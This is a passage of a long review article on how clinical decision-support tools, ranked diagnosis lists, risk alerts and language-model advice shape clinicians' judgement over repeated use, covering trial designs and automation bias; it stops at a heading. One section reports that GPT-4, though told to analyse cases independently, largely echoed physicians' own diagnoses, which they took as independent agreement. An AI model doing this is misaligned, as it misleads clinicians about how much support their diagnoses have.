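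Unassisted decisions can also be a poor baseline. If researchers ran such a trial among the long-term users in the worked example, at the start they would compare 76% with the tool to 66% without it and report a gain of 10 points. The gain over clinicians who never had the tool is 6 points. The other 4 are the decline in unaided performance that the tool caused, which the researchers would be counting as a benefit. Yuichi Mori raised this possibility about colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. He was the senior author of a study in which doctors found fewer growths without AI after their clinics introduced it, and he suggested that continuous AI exposure might have affected the unaided examinations in earlier trials too.

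Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases influenced later decisions in a Wisconsin court, where a single judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. They found no significant influence of one case on the next. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected the kind of influence that concerns them, because it checks whether the *order* of cases with and without a score makes a difference. The judge still sees scores for half the cases in every reordering. If the judge's reliance on the scores depends on that share, it soon settles at a steady level and order no longer matters.

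Raji and Liu then reassigned the court's cases to simulated judges, whose reliance depended on how often they saw a score. Changing how the scores were allocated altered the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because Raji and Liu chose the rule the simulated judges followed, the simulation shows how large the error could be but doesn't measure the actual error in Wisconsin.

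### How many trials deal with repeated exposure

Very few researchers have designed trials to measure change over repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, published between January 2023 and June 2026, of which 149 were in medicine. All the trials included people who used the algorithm more than once, but researchers in only 51 of them examined whether its effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered after the algorithm was gone.

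Most of the other trials could not have answered this question even with a better analysis. Researchers ran 206 of the 274 in a laboratory or with written cases, and the median number of decisions per person was 28, which a busy clinic can produce in a day or two. The median trial had 89 decision-makers. In the most favourable of the automation-bias simulations described above, the staggered design needed about twice that many to become the more accurate one.

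The count of 51 is approximate. The AI tool Elicit did the searching, screening and first round of data extraction. Wang then checked the results by hand and changed the answer on repeated exposure for 36 trials. Even if the true figure were somewhat higher, most trials would still measure something close to a first encounter.

### What the four effects leave out

The definitions fit a tool that stays the same throughout the trial and recommends one action for a decision with few possible answers. A sepsis alert left unchanged for a year comes close. Ranked diagnoses fit less well, because a clinician who settles on the third of ten has accepted a suggestion from the list but overridden its ranking. Prefilled notes fit worst, because signing one involves dozens of small decisions about what to keep, most of which go unrecorded.

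Large language models cause a further difficulty, which Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge. The models' output depends on what the user types, and some models adapt to the user over time. After two years both the clinician and the software have changed, so a comparison of long-term and new users mixes the two changes. Ordinary software updates cause a milder version of the same problem.

The framework also assumes that clinicians do not influence one another, which is rarely true in a hospital. A junior doctor without the tool may pick up habits from a consultant who has it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole departments or sites when this is likely, but a trial with ten schedules then needs at least ten departments. Clinicians who have never used these tools will also become harder to find as more hospitals switch them on.

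A more basic limit is that these trials usually measure whether the decision was right, not what the clinician noticed. Suppose two clinicians see the invented patient with breathlessness, a long flight and a sore calf. One asks about the calf and orders a test for a clot. The other orders the same test because the risk score is red. Both are correct, so a trial would record no difference between them. The difference would appear only with a patient whose score was wrongly low, or on a day without the software.

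Even then, a written case may not reveal it, because the case already mentions the calf pain and the clinician doesn't have to ask about it. Researchers could use an actor who mentions the calf pain only when asked, and count how many long-term users and never-users ask. They could also have clinicians list the findings that matter before choosing a diagnosis. Either measure could replace accuracy in the four formulas.

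### One-off vignettes and before-and-after studies

Most experiments on decision support use vignettes (short written cases), shown with and without the software's output. Researchers know the right answer to each case and can make the software wrong on purpose. This gives a clean estimate of the immediate effect, provided the participants have not been using similar tools for years, but it doesn't show whether the effect persists. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, makes the same criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions generally, most of which takes place in single sessions. He adds that the newer studies that follow people over time mostly track trust and reliance. These measures can miss a loss of skill, because a clinician might rely on a tool appropriately while losing the ability to manage without it.

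A before-and-after study follows the same clinicians or clinics in real practice over months or years. Anything else that changes during that time may account for part of the result. Mori's colonoscopy study, for example, compared unaided examinations before and after AI arrived, so a change in the patients or the workload could have produced some of the difference. The study's measure is close to a skilling effect, except that it compares against earlier examinations instead of against doctors who never had AI.

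A simple before-and-after comparison can badly mislead when prescribing is also changing for other reasons. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) examines physicians whose record system, Practice Fusion, contained a prompt that promoted long-acting opioids from July 2016 until spring 2019. These physicians averaged 16.2 long-acting opioid claims a year in 2013–2015 and 9.5 in 2019–2021. This 41% drop reflects the general decline in opioid prescribing as regulators and guideline writers became stricter, but a before-and-after comparison would make it look like an effect of the prompt.

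### Difference-in-differences

The usual remedy is to compare the tool's users with a group that did not have it over the same years. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call this arguably the most popular research design when researchers cannot randomise. The basic form has two groups and two periods, and the estimate is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the comparison group.

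Claims in Li and Zhou's comparison group fell from 17.5 to 8.7 a year, a drop of 8.8. The exposed physicians' claims fell by 6.7. Subtracting one change from the other gives about 2.1 *more* claims a year than expected, so the apparent benefit becomes a lasting harm. (Li and Zhou's own estimates also adjust for the physician, the area and the patients.)

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the prompt, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't test it directly, because they can't observe how the exposed physicians would have behaved without the prompt. They can only make it more believable, usually by showing that the groups followed similar trends beforehand, as *Estimating the causal effect of a quality assurance program* did for German hospitals. The paper also had to specify the scale on which the trends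 were parallel. Two groups that start at different levels can fall by the same percentage but by different amounts, so the choice of scale can affect the result.

Li and Zhou make a fairly strong case. The physicians had chosen their record system before the prompt existed and could hardly have anticipated it. Very few switched systems. Trends in the two groups did not differ significantly before the prompt. As a placebo test, they looked at short-acting opioids, which the prompt did not promote, and found no significant difference between the groups while the prompt was active.

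Similar trends before adoption are not always enough to show that a system caused a later change. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined whether an online consultation system changed antibiotic prescribing. The conventional check found no problem with the trends in the year before adoption. But the estimated effect was no longer statistically significant in any period when the analysis allowed the small difference in trends before adoption to continue in a straight line afterwards.

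Standard versions of the method also assume that an exposure continues once it begins. Baker and colleagues treat exposures that turn on and off as a separate problem in their *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2025). Li and Zhou handle it by running the analysis twice. They first compare the years before the prompt with the years when it was active, then drop the active years and compare the years before the prompt with those after its removal. The first comparison gives something like a global effect and the second something like a skilling effect, but for prescribing rather than accuracy. Neither separates the immediate effect from habituation, because the prompt reached all the exposed physicians at about the same time, leaving no later first-time users for comparison.

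### Logs, edited drafts, eye tracking and interviews

Hospitals already have a great deal of data on repeated use in override logs, which record each time a clinician dismisses an alert or changes a suggestion, often over many years. A falling override rate is hard to interpret because the tool may have improved, clinicians may have learned to trust it where it is reliable, or they may have stopped checking. Like prescribing data, override logs also cannot show which clinicians would have made the same decision without the tool. Researchers could learn much more by hiding the advice for a random sample of cases and recording what the tool would have advised, although the clinicians would still be using it for other cases.

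By comparing drafts with signed notes, researchers can see every word a clinician added, deleted or changed, and can follow the same clinician from the first week to the hundredth. But they can't tell whether the clinician checked and approved an unchanged sentence or never read it. If a symptom is missing from both the draft and the signed note, researchers need the recording of the visit to find it. Fewer edits over time could mean better drafts or less careful reading, and only an independent check of the notes' accuracy would show which.

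Eye tracking is a more direct measure of what clinicians notice. A camera records where on the screen they look, in what order and for how long, so researchers could see whether long-term users go to the top of a ranked list before they read the history. But people can look at a word without taking it in. To study lasting change, researchers would have to repeat the recordings over months and include sessions without the tool. Even then, the recordings would not show which questions clinicians no longer ask their patients.

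Interviews can reveal reasons that none of these records contain. Wang and Baiocchi recommend them for finding out whether a tool's benefit is shrinking because clinicians over-rely on it or because they ignore it. But clinicians can only report influences they are aware of, and most prescribers in the pilot study of a 15-pill default had not noticed that the default had changed. Interviews are therefore better evidence of how clinicians understand a tool than of how much it influences them.

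Much of the literature on long-term use relies on what clinicians report. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) collected 67 papers on hospital systems and sorted the findings by how long each system had been running. Of these papers, 52% used surveys or questionnaires, 33% used interviews, and 19% used data from the system itself.

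The results from Newton and colleagues give some support to the view that clinicians learn from experience. In the first six months, clinicians complained about lost time, missing instructions and not being able to see how the systems worked. They rarely expressed doubts about the accuracy of the data behind the recommendations until months 7 to 12. In studies done two to five years after introduction, clinicians often described combining the software's advice with their own judgement and rejecting advice that did not fit. Newton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people judge a system's limits better as they get to know it, which would count against the idea that long use makes clinicians less critical.

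That evidence is weak, because the early and late findings come from different hospitals using different software, and almost none of the studies were designed to follow the same clinicians over time. Only six studies covered the period from two to five years. Hospitals may also have abandoned the systems that clinicians disliked most, which would make the remaining ones look better understood. And a clinician who has stopped questioning a tool could sincerely describe using it alongside their own judgement. Newton and colleagues found that clinicians seldom mentioned good or bad outcomes after the first year. They suggest that clinicians may stop noticing a system once it becomes routine, or that researchers had stopped asking about its benefits. They also had to exclude 196 otherwise eligible papers that did not report how long the system had been in use.

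## Ranked diagnoses and what clinicians consider first

A ranked list of diagnoses can appear before the clinician has asked a question or ordered a test, whereas a preset dose appears after the clinician has decided what is wrong. Doctors usually form one or a few hypotheses within seconds of hearing the main complaint, and these guide what they ask next. A list that changes those hypotheses can therefore change the evidence the clinician collects.

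Most research on ranked lists of diagnoses uses written cases or actors playing patients and takes a few hours of each clinician's time, so it mainly measures the lists' immediate effect.

### Order

For the hypothetical patient with breathlessness, a long flight and a sore calf, the software ranks heart failure first and pulmonary embolism fourth. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) write in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* that physicians usually pursue about three diagnoses at a time. A clinician who pursues only the top three on this list would not pursue pulmonary embolism.

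Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003), in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, studied 70 residents using Quick Medical Reference, a program that listed possible diagnoses for the findings a clinician typed in. After a few hours of training and two months' access to the program, each resident worked through four difficult written cases. For each case, they wrote down their own diagnoses, consulted the program and revised their answer. Across 272 cases, changes in the residents' answers were related to whether the correct diagnosis was among the first ten on the screen.

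This does not show that the position caused the changes. The program was more likely to display the correct diagnosis prominently for residents who had already thought of it, presumably because they typed in the findings that pointed to it. Berner and colleagues also found that residents stayed close to their initial diagnoses after seeing the list. The study is partly out of date, because newer software can take findings from the record or from a recording of the visit, so its ranking depends less on what the clinician already suspects.

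Harada and colleagues analysed data from a randomised trial in which 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital read 16 short cases and had two minutes to write up to three diagnoses for each. Half of them also saw ten suggestions from an AI system. Of the diagnoses these physicians wrote, 70.2% were on the AI's list, compared with 55.1% for physicians who did not see it. The gap was 10.2 percentage points for the first diagnosis, 17.6 points for the second and 18.6 points for the third. The list seems to have influenced the alternatives more than the first diagnosis, and for the invented patient the embolism would probably be one of the alternatives.

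Experience may also matter. Most interns in the trial said they read the AI's list straight after the case, while most of the more senior physicians said they formed their own diagnoses first. Among attending physicians, who have finished their training, the gap was under 10 points and not statistically significant, but the trial included only nine of them.

Neither study isolates the effect of order. The randomised comparison in Japan measures the effect of having a list versus having none. Researchers would have to show different clinicians the same diagnoses in different orders to isolate the effect of order.

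### Omission

Suppose instead that the software leaves embolism off the list because nobody recorded the calf pain. The clinician then has to think of embolism unaided while looking at ten other plausible explanations.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested a diagnosis checklist with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients, all short of breath, and could choose from 30 tests. Some students received an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for half their cases. The researchers warned these students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list. Students with the list diagnosed 75% of cases correctly when it included the answer and 43% when it did not, compared with 49% for students without a list.

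The 6-point loss from an incomplete list was not statistically significant, and other results suggest that the list did not stop students from considering the correct diagnosis. A further group had no list but wrote down every diagnosis they considered, and included the correct one in 69% of cases, compared with 66% for students with an incomplete list. Most of the gap between 75% and 43% therefore reflects the benefit of a complete list.

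However, students with an incomplete list were more confident, averaging 68 on a scale from 10 to 100, compared with 59 for students who had no list and were slightly more accurate. Writing down hypotheses may explain part of this difference, since students who did so without a list averaged 65. But a clinician who has worked through a long list of causes could easily feel that the search was thorough, and would then be less likely to go back and ask about the calf.

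The Japanese trial had similar results. In its main report, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, physicians who saw the AI's list were right in 84.1% of cases when it contained the correct diagnosis, compared with 72.7% for those who did not see it. When the list did not contain the correct diagnosis, the figures were 30.7% with the list and 38.6% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups.

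Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a list improves average accuracy if it contains the correct diagnosis more than about 41% of the time. The threshold from the Berlin results is 19%. Even fairly poor software could exceed both. In *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, the correct diagnosis appeared in half of the ten-item lists from an automated history-taking system, and current language models do much better on written cases. But even when average accuracy improves, only patients whose disease is on the list benefit, and those with a disease the software tends to miss are worse off.

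### Which questions and tests come next

A clinician who first considers heart failure asks the invented patient about swollen ankles and sleeping propped up on pillows, and orders BNP, a blood test for strain on the heart. One who first considers embolism asks about travel and sore legs, and orders a test for clots. Each then has evidence mainly about the diagnosis they considered first.

There is evidence from real patients in emergency departments, although the physicians there were shown a note written by staff rather than a suggestion from decision support. AHRQ PSNet's *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023) summarises a study by Ly, Shekelle and Song of patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Before the physician saw each patient, staff recorded the reason for the visit, and some of these notes mentioned heart failure. When they did, physicians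 were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for pulmonary embolism, and took about 15 minutes longer if they did test. They were also 6.9 points more likely to order BNP.

About the same proportion of patients in each group eventually turned out to have an embolism, but a smaller proportion were diagnosed with one in the emergency department when the note mentioned heart failure. Less testing for clots would have been sensible if staff had mentioned heart failure mainly when the symptoms looked like it, but then embolisms should have been less common in that group. The mention of heart failure therefore seems to have reduced physicians' testing even though it had little bearing on the risk of a clot.

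A starting diagnosis can also change how a clinician interprets later information. Three online experiments with family doctors in England, published in 2022, examined this. In the second, 248 doctors read short descriptions of patients, gave a diagnosis and rated how certain they were. They could then request up to seven more facts, which the researchers had written to be neutral. Doctors who were more certain at the start requested fewer facts, about 8% fewer for each extra point on a ten-point certainty scale. They also judged the facts they received to support their diagnosis more strongly, and changed their minds less often.

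The researchers had hoped that a list of 12 possible diagnoses would make doctors less certain and more curious. The list had no clear effect on certainty or on the number of requests, and doctors who had it rated the neutral facts as slightly more supportive of their first idea. Perhaps they found their own diagnosis on the list and took that as confirmation. In the third experiment, the researchers removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Doctors' odds of changing their diagnosis were about twice as high as when the list included it, but no higher than with no list. This evidence is modest because the two lists went to separate samples of doctors and most of the other differences were not significant.

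Suppose the invented patient has one slightly swollen ankle. This fits a clot better than heart failure, which usually makes both ankles swell. But a clinician who suspects heart failure, and has just seen it at the top of the list, may put the swelling down to fluid from a failing heart.

Lists can also broaden a clinician's questions. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, suggestions that came before doctors began testing their own ideas raised accuracy by 6%. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, built such suggestions into a record system and had 34 general practitioners use it with actors playing patients. Accuracy improved without a significant increase in tests or visit length. In a later analysis of the doctors' notes, those written without suggestions contained mostly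 observations relevant to the final diagnosis, while those written with suggestions also included observations relevant to other possibilities.

Timing may explain why these results look better than those of the online experiments, in which doctors had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the list. The simulations were also longer and more realistic, and doctors could ask as many questions as they liked. All these studies used suggestions prepared by researchers or produced by older software, so they are better evidence of how doctors react to a list than of how well a current system performs.

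### A trial with planted errors

Unlike these older lists, language models also give reasons, in fluent prose. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians could cope when such advice was wrong. They ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

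Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult conventional references and recommendations from GPT-4o, which was then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Twenty-two physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

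Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

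A single wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups scored the same on the other half, the average loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. That average also includes physicians who never opened the advice.

All the participants had taken the training, so the trial shows that 20 hours of it did not prevent the harm, but not whether it reduced it. There was also no group without AI advice. Some of the 14 points must reflect correct advice that one group had and the other lacked, and the trial cannot show how far, if at all, the errors pulled physicians below what they would have scored alone. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way of helping physicians to judge when the advice deserved scrutiny.)

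### Whether the source of the error matters

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A misleading referral letter or a senior colleague's mistaken hunch might have had the same effect. The study of emergency departments gives their argument some support, since a few words from a person changed which tests physicians ordered.

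To decide between these explanations, a study would need a control group that receives the same flawed text on the same cases, with a human colleague named as its author. Only a larger drop in scores under the ChatGPT label would support automation bias. Researchers should also label some correct advice both ways, because physicians might follow a machine more often whether it is right or wrong. In that case, the ChatGPT label would raise their scores when the advice is correct and lower them when it is flawed.

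Adding a control group that received no advice would test whether physicians abandoned diagnoses they would have reached alone, which is automation bias in the ordinary sense. A trial could show this without showing that a machine is more persuasive than a colleague, so the dispute is partly about what "automation bias" should cover.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) came closest to running the decisive comparison in *Do as AI say*. They gave physicians diagnostic advice on X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under both labels, which favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. But the label did matter in a follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which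 used only correct advice and found that physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from AI.

The evidence so far suggests that most of the harm in the Pakistani trial would also have occurred with a human source, although nobody has tested this with a language model's full written reasoning. Even if the labels made no difference, the software could still be the greater danger in practice. It can produce confident, well-organised advice for every patient, which no colleague has time to do. A widely used model may also make the same mistake in thousands of consultations, whereas colleagues' mistakes vary. If repeated exposure does change what clinicians think of first, errors that are consistently similar are the most likely to cause that change.

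### Who goes first

If early advice crowds out clinicians' own ideas, having them answer first may help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with consulting the AI first. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case and could read the AI's ranked diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered using conventional references, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised those answers. The system also produced a table showing where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

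Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians went first, compared with 75% using conventional references alone. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from physicians with AI. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the clinician-first group, so some of that group's improvement could be due to a second look at the case.

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16. Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not improve physicians' answers in this trial, and it may have made their final diagnoses and next steps worse. However, the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors,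 so the trial was a weak test of independent first answers, which are most valuable when the advice is wrong.

Everett and colleagues found clear signs that the AI anchored on the clinicians' answers. The system was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. The researchers sampled 29 cases from each group and counted how often this supposedly independent analysis contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had already received the physician's answers. When it had not, its diagnoses matched all three from a physician in the other group in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

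If the clinician enters heart failure, asthma and anaemia for the invented patient and the AI returns a list that includes all three, the clinician is likely to take this as independent agreement, when the AI may only be repeating what it was told. About 97% of physicians in the trial said seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. Hiding the physician's answer from the AI until it has finished its own list would avoid this problem, and would be more reliable than instructing the AI to ignore the answer.

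It is less clear whether the clinicians anchored on the AI. Everett and colleagues suggest that advice is more persuasive when it comes first, but they did not measure this. The AI-first group could have scored better on next steps because they anchored on a mostly correct source, or because they used good advice sensibly. A trial could separate these explanations by planting errors in the AI's advice, both when it comes first and when it comes second, because only physicians who had anchored would follow the AI just as readily when the case contradicted it.

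Clinicians who make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions can also stick with a wrong one. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was different, they corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their errors. Some of the AI's alternatives were also wrong, so not every uncorrected error came from rejecting a correct suggestion. The specialists also occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with an incorrect suggestion.

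### What long use might do to unaided thinking

Physicians in the trial of workflows completed about four cases each. Newer studies are not much longer. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), each physician diagnosed five cases. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians split 200 written scenarios, or about 22 each. Many participants in recent studies already use AI at work, so even the "unaided" answers may come from people with some exposure to it. Among the physicians Everett and colleagues recruited, 39% used generative AI at least weekly.

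In *Accuracy and Effects of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) assessed a system that suggested diagnoses, using 34,113 hospital records from December 2016 to February 2019. Such records can't show which diagnoses a doctor would have thought of without the system.

Long use could plausibly change this. People judge a diagnosis more likely when it comes to mind easily, and recent experience makes it come to mind more easily. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* reports an experiment by Silvia Mamede and colleagues in which second-year residents made this kind of error on cases that resembled earlier ones. A clinician who reads "heart failure" at the top of a list several times a week might also start to think of it sooner. But earlier cases do not always have this effect. In another experiment, prior exposure changed the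 diagnoses of medical students in their early years but did not affect the accuracy of residents or senior staff.

The little evidence available suggests that clinicians may not learn to discount a list after seeing its mistakes. Such learning would limit any lasting effect. The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order made no difference to whether they accepted later ones.

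Repeated use could instead improve clinicians' own skills. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), trainees who learned with AI generally outscored conventionally trained ones over four rounds of training and exams. If that advantage holds with the AI off, the trainees have become more skilled themselves. However, spotting a cleft on a scan is a much narrower task than deciding what to ask a breathless patient.

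Some clinicians think they have noticed a change in themselves. Popokh, a trainee quoted in Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025), used AI after virtually every patient for a time. One evening he realised he had not thought about a single patient independently that day, and he decided to settle on his own diagnosis first from then on. His story shows how quickly consulting a list can become routine. Because he had stopped trying to think of diagnoses himself, it isn't evidence that he had become worse at it.

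No 2026 study appears to have tested whether long-term use of ranked diagnosis lists changes which diagnoses clinicians think of unaided. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, found little field evidence of lost skill in any profession, only one contested study of colonoscopy and some small or correlational findings.

A direct test would measure the skilling effect on the diagnoses clinicians think of, not on accuracy. Clinicians who have long used ranked lists and clinicians who have never used them would each see an actor playing a patient with a new complaint, with no list available. After a minute or two, they would write down, in order, every diagnosis they were considering.

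Even a clear difference between those groups could reflect a general loss of practice. To test whether the list's *content* had shaped clinicians' thinking, researchers could randomise hospitals to two versions of the same software, one ranking diagnoses by likelihood and the other by urgency, and switch both off after a year. If clinicians who had used the urgency ranking then thought of embolism earlier than the others, loss of practice could not explain the difference, because both groups had relied on software for equally long. The researchers would then need to check whether thinking of embolism earlier led clinicians to find more clots or only to order more scans.

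## Risk scores, alerts and what clinicians learn to ignore

Unlike a ranked list of diagnoses, a risk score covers a single event, and it often prompts no action until it crosses a threshold. The threshold affects which patients get attention and how many false alarms clinicians receive, and those false alarms may affect how clinicians respond to the next alert.

### From a number to a flag

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that an inpatient will suddenly get worse. The software recalculates the score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes using 31 items in the patient's record. A score of 65 does not mean a 65% chance of deterioration. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* explains that reading the index as a probability would tend to overstate the risk. Hospitals therefore use a threshold to decide when a score calls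 for action.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital chose a risk score of 65 as its alert threshold. In a test on the hospital's own patients, about one in five alerts at this threshold was correct, and the alerts caught about one in five of the patients who got worse. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and physician received a message asking them to meet and work through a checklist. They received no message about a patient whose score peaked at 64.9, although the risk was practically the same.

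That lets researchers measure the alert's effect by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it. At the threshold, the alert and the meeting together reduced emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The effect on deaths was not significant.

A flag can strongly affect care even when it adds almost no information. PSA is a protein from the prostate, and a high level in the blood can be a sign of cancer. In *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests*, Lewicki, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 38,042 screening tests at the University of Michigan. The record marked a result as abnormal if it was above a limit for the man's age. For a man of 55 the limit was 3.5, so 3.4 was normal and 3.6 was abnormal. Estimated cancer risk rose smoothly across the limit, but follow-up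 care increased sharply. With the flag, the odds of a repeat test within six months were about 14 times as high, the odds of referral to a urologist 10 times as high, and the odds of a scan or biopsy about 14 times as high. Odds ratios can exaggerate differences in probability, but these are still very large jumps for men with nearly identical results. In a separate analysis of men in their sixties, the effect on repeat tests was not significant. The limits came from data collected around the 1990s, which Lewicki and colleagues consider outdated.

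In *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, some general practitioners and people who had experienced depression preferred the categories "low, medium and high" to percentages, and one participant said people "glaze over" when they hear numbers. But a category hides differences between the patients in it. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a unitless score that triggers an amber or red alert at preset levels. A patient who has just turned amber gets the same alert as one who is about to turn red.

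The wording of the advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, clinicians and other participants decided whether to call the police in an emergency, with advice from a deliberately biased AI system. They tended to follow the system when it recommended calling the police, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence. This suggests that a flag leaves more room for judgement than a recommendation. The PSA flag made no recommendation either, but doctors already know what usually follows an abnormal screening test, so they may have read it as an instruction.

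### Six false alerts for each true one

Suppose an alert predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, and that 2% of patients on a ward would develop it. The alert has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it fires for 80% of the patients who would develop shock. It has 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of those who would not. For 10,000 patients, the numbers are:

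| | Would develop shock | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts, or 14%, are true. A clinician sees about six false alerts for each true one, even though the tool sounds accurate. False alerts outnumber true ones because there are 49 times as many patients who would not develop shock as patients who would. In an intensive care unit where 10% of patients would develop it, 47% of the same tool's alerts would be true.

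A clinician on the first ward who dismissed every alert would be right 86% of the time, and would have a 22% chance of seeing ten false alerts in a row, so dismissal could easily become routine. But a patient's probability of shock is still 14% after an alert, compared with 2% before it. If checking takes two minutes, the clinician spends about 14 minutes for each true case, which is probably worth the time because shock is so dangerous.

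A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. If it lowered sensitivity to 50% and raised specificity to 98%, the tool would produce 100 true alerts and 196 false ones, or about two false alerts for each true one. But it would miss 100 patients instead of 40. Whoever sets the threshold has to balance interrupting clinicians against missing patients, and the clinicians who receive the alerts may not know what balance that person chose.

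Some real tools do worse than this example. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested a widely used sepsis alert in two county emergency departments. Only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or about 12 false alerts for each true one, and it caught 14.7% of cases. When a patient with sepsis did trigger an alert, half the time it came after the sepsis had begun. Clinicians may learn to ignore late alerts much as they do false ones, because they often already know the patient has sepsis. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* describes a newer model for patients with long stays in intensive care. At its best thresholds, at most 21% of its alerts were correct.

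An alert may still be useful even if it often gives false alarms. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower relative risk of death with sepsis alerts. Hospitals that introduced alerts may have improved their sepsis care in other ways, so the alerts may not account for all of that difference.

### Few chances to catch an error

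The bottom row of the table shows the opposite problem. When the tool gives no alert, only about one patient in 220 goes on to develop shock. Clinicians therefore have frequent reasons to doubt an alert but hardly any reason to doubt the absence of one.

A more accurate tool gives clinicians less practice in catching errors. If its output is wrong for one patient in 500 and a clinician sees ten outputs a day, an error comes up about once every 50 working days. If the clinician carefully checks one output in ten, they will find an error about once in two years. By then the software may have changed, and its errors may look different.

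AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if a model rarely makes errors, a tendency it calls "automation complacency". It bases this warning on research into how people work with automated systems in general, so the size of the effect for clinical risk scores is uncertain. Researchers could measure it by showing new and long-term users the same planted errors and comparing how many each group caught. Even if long-term users caught fewer, patients might still be better off with the tool, because an accurate tool leaves few errors to catch.

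### Whether responses fall over time

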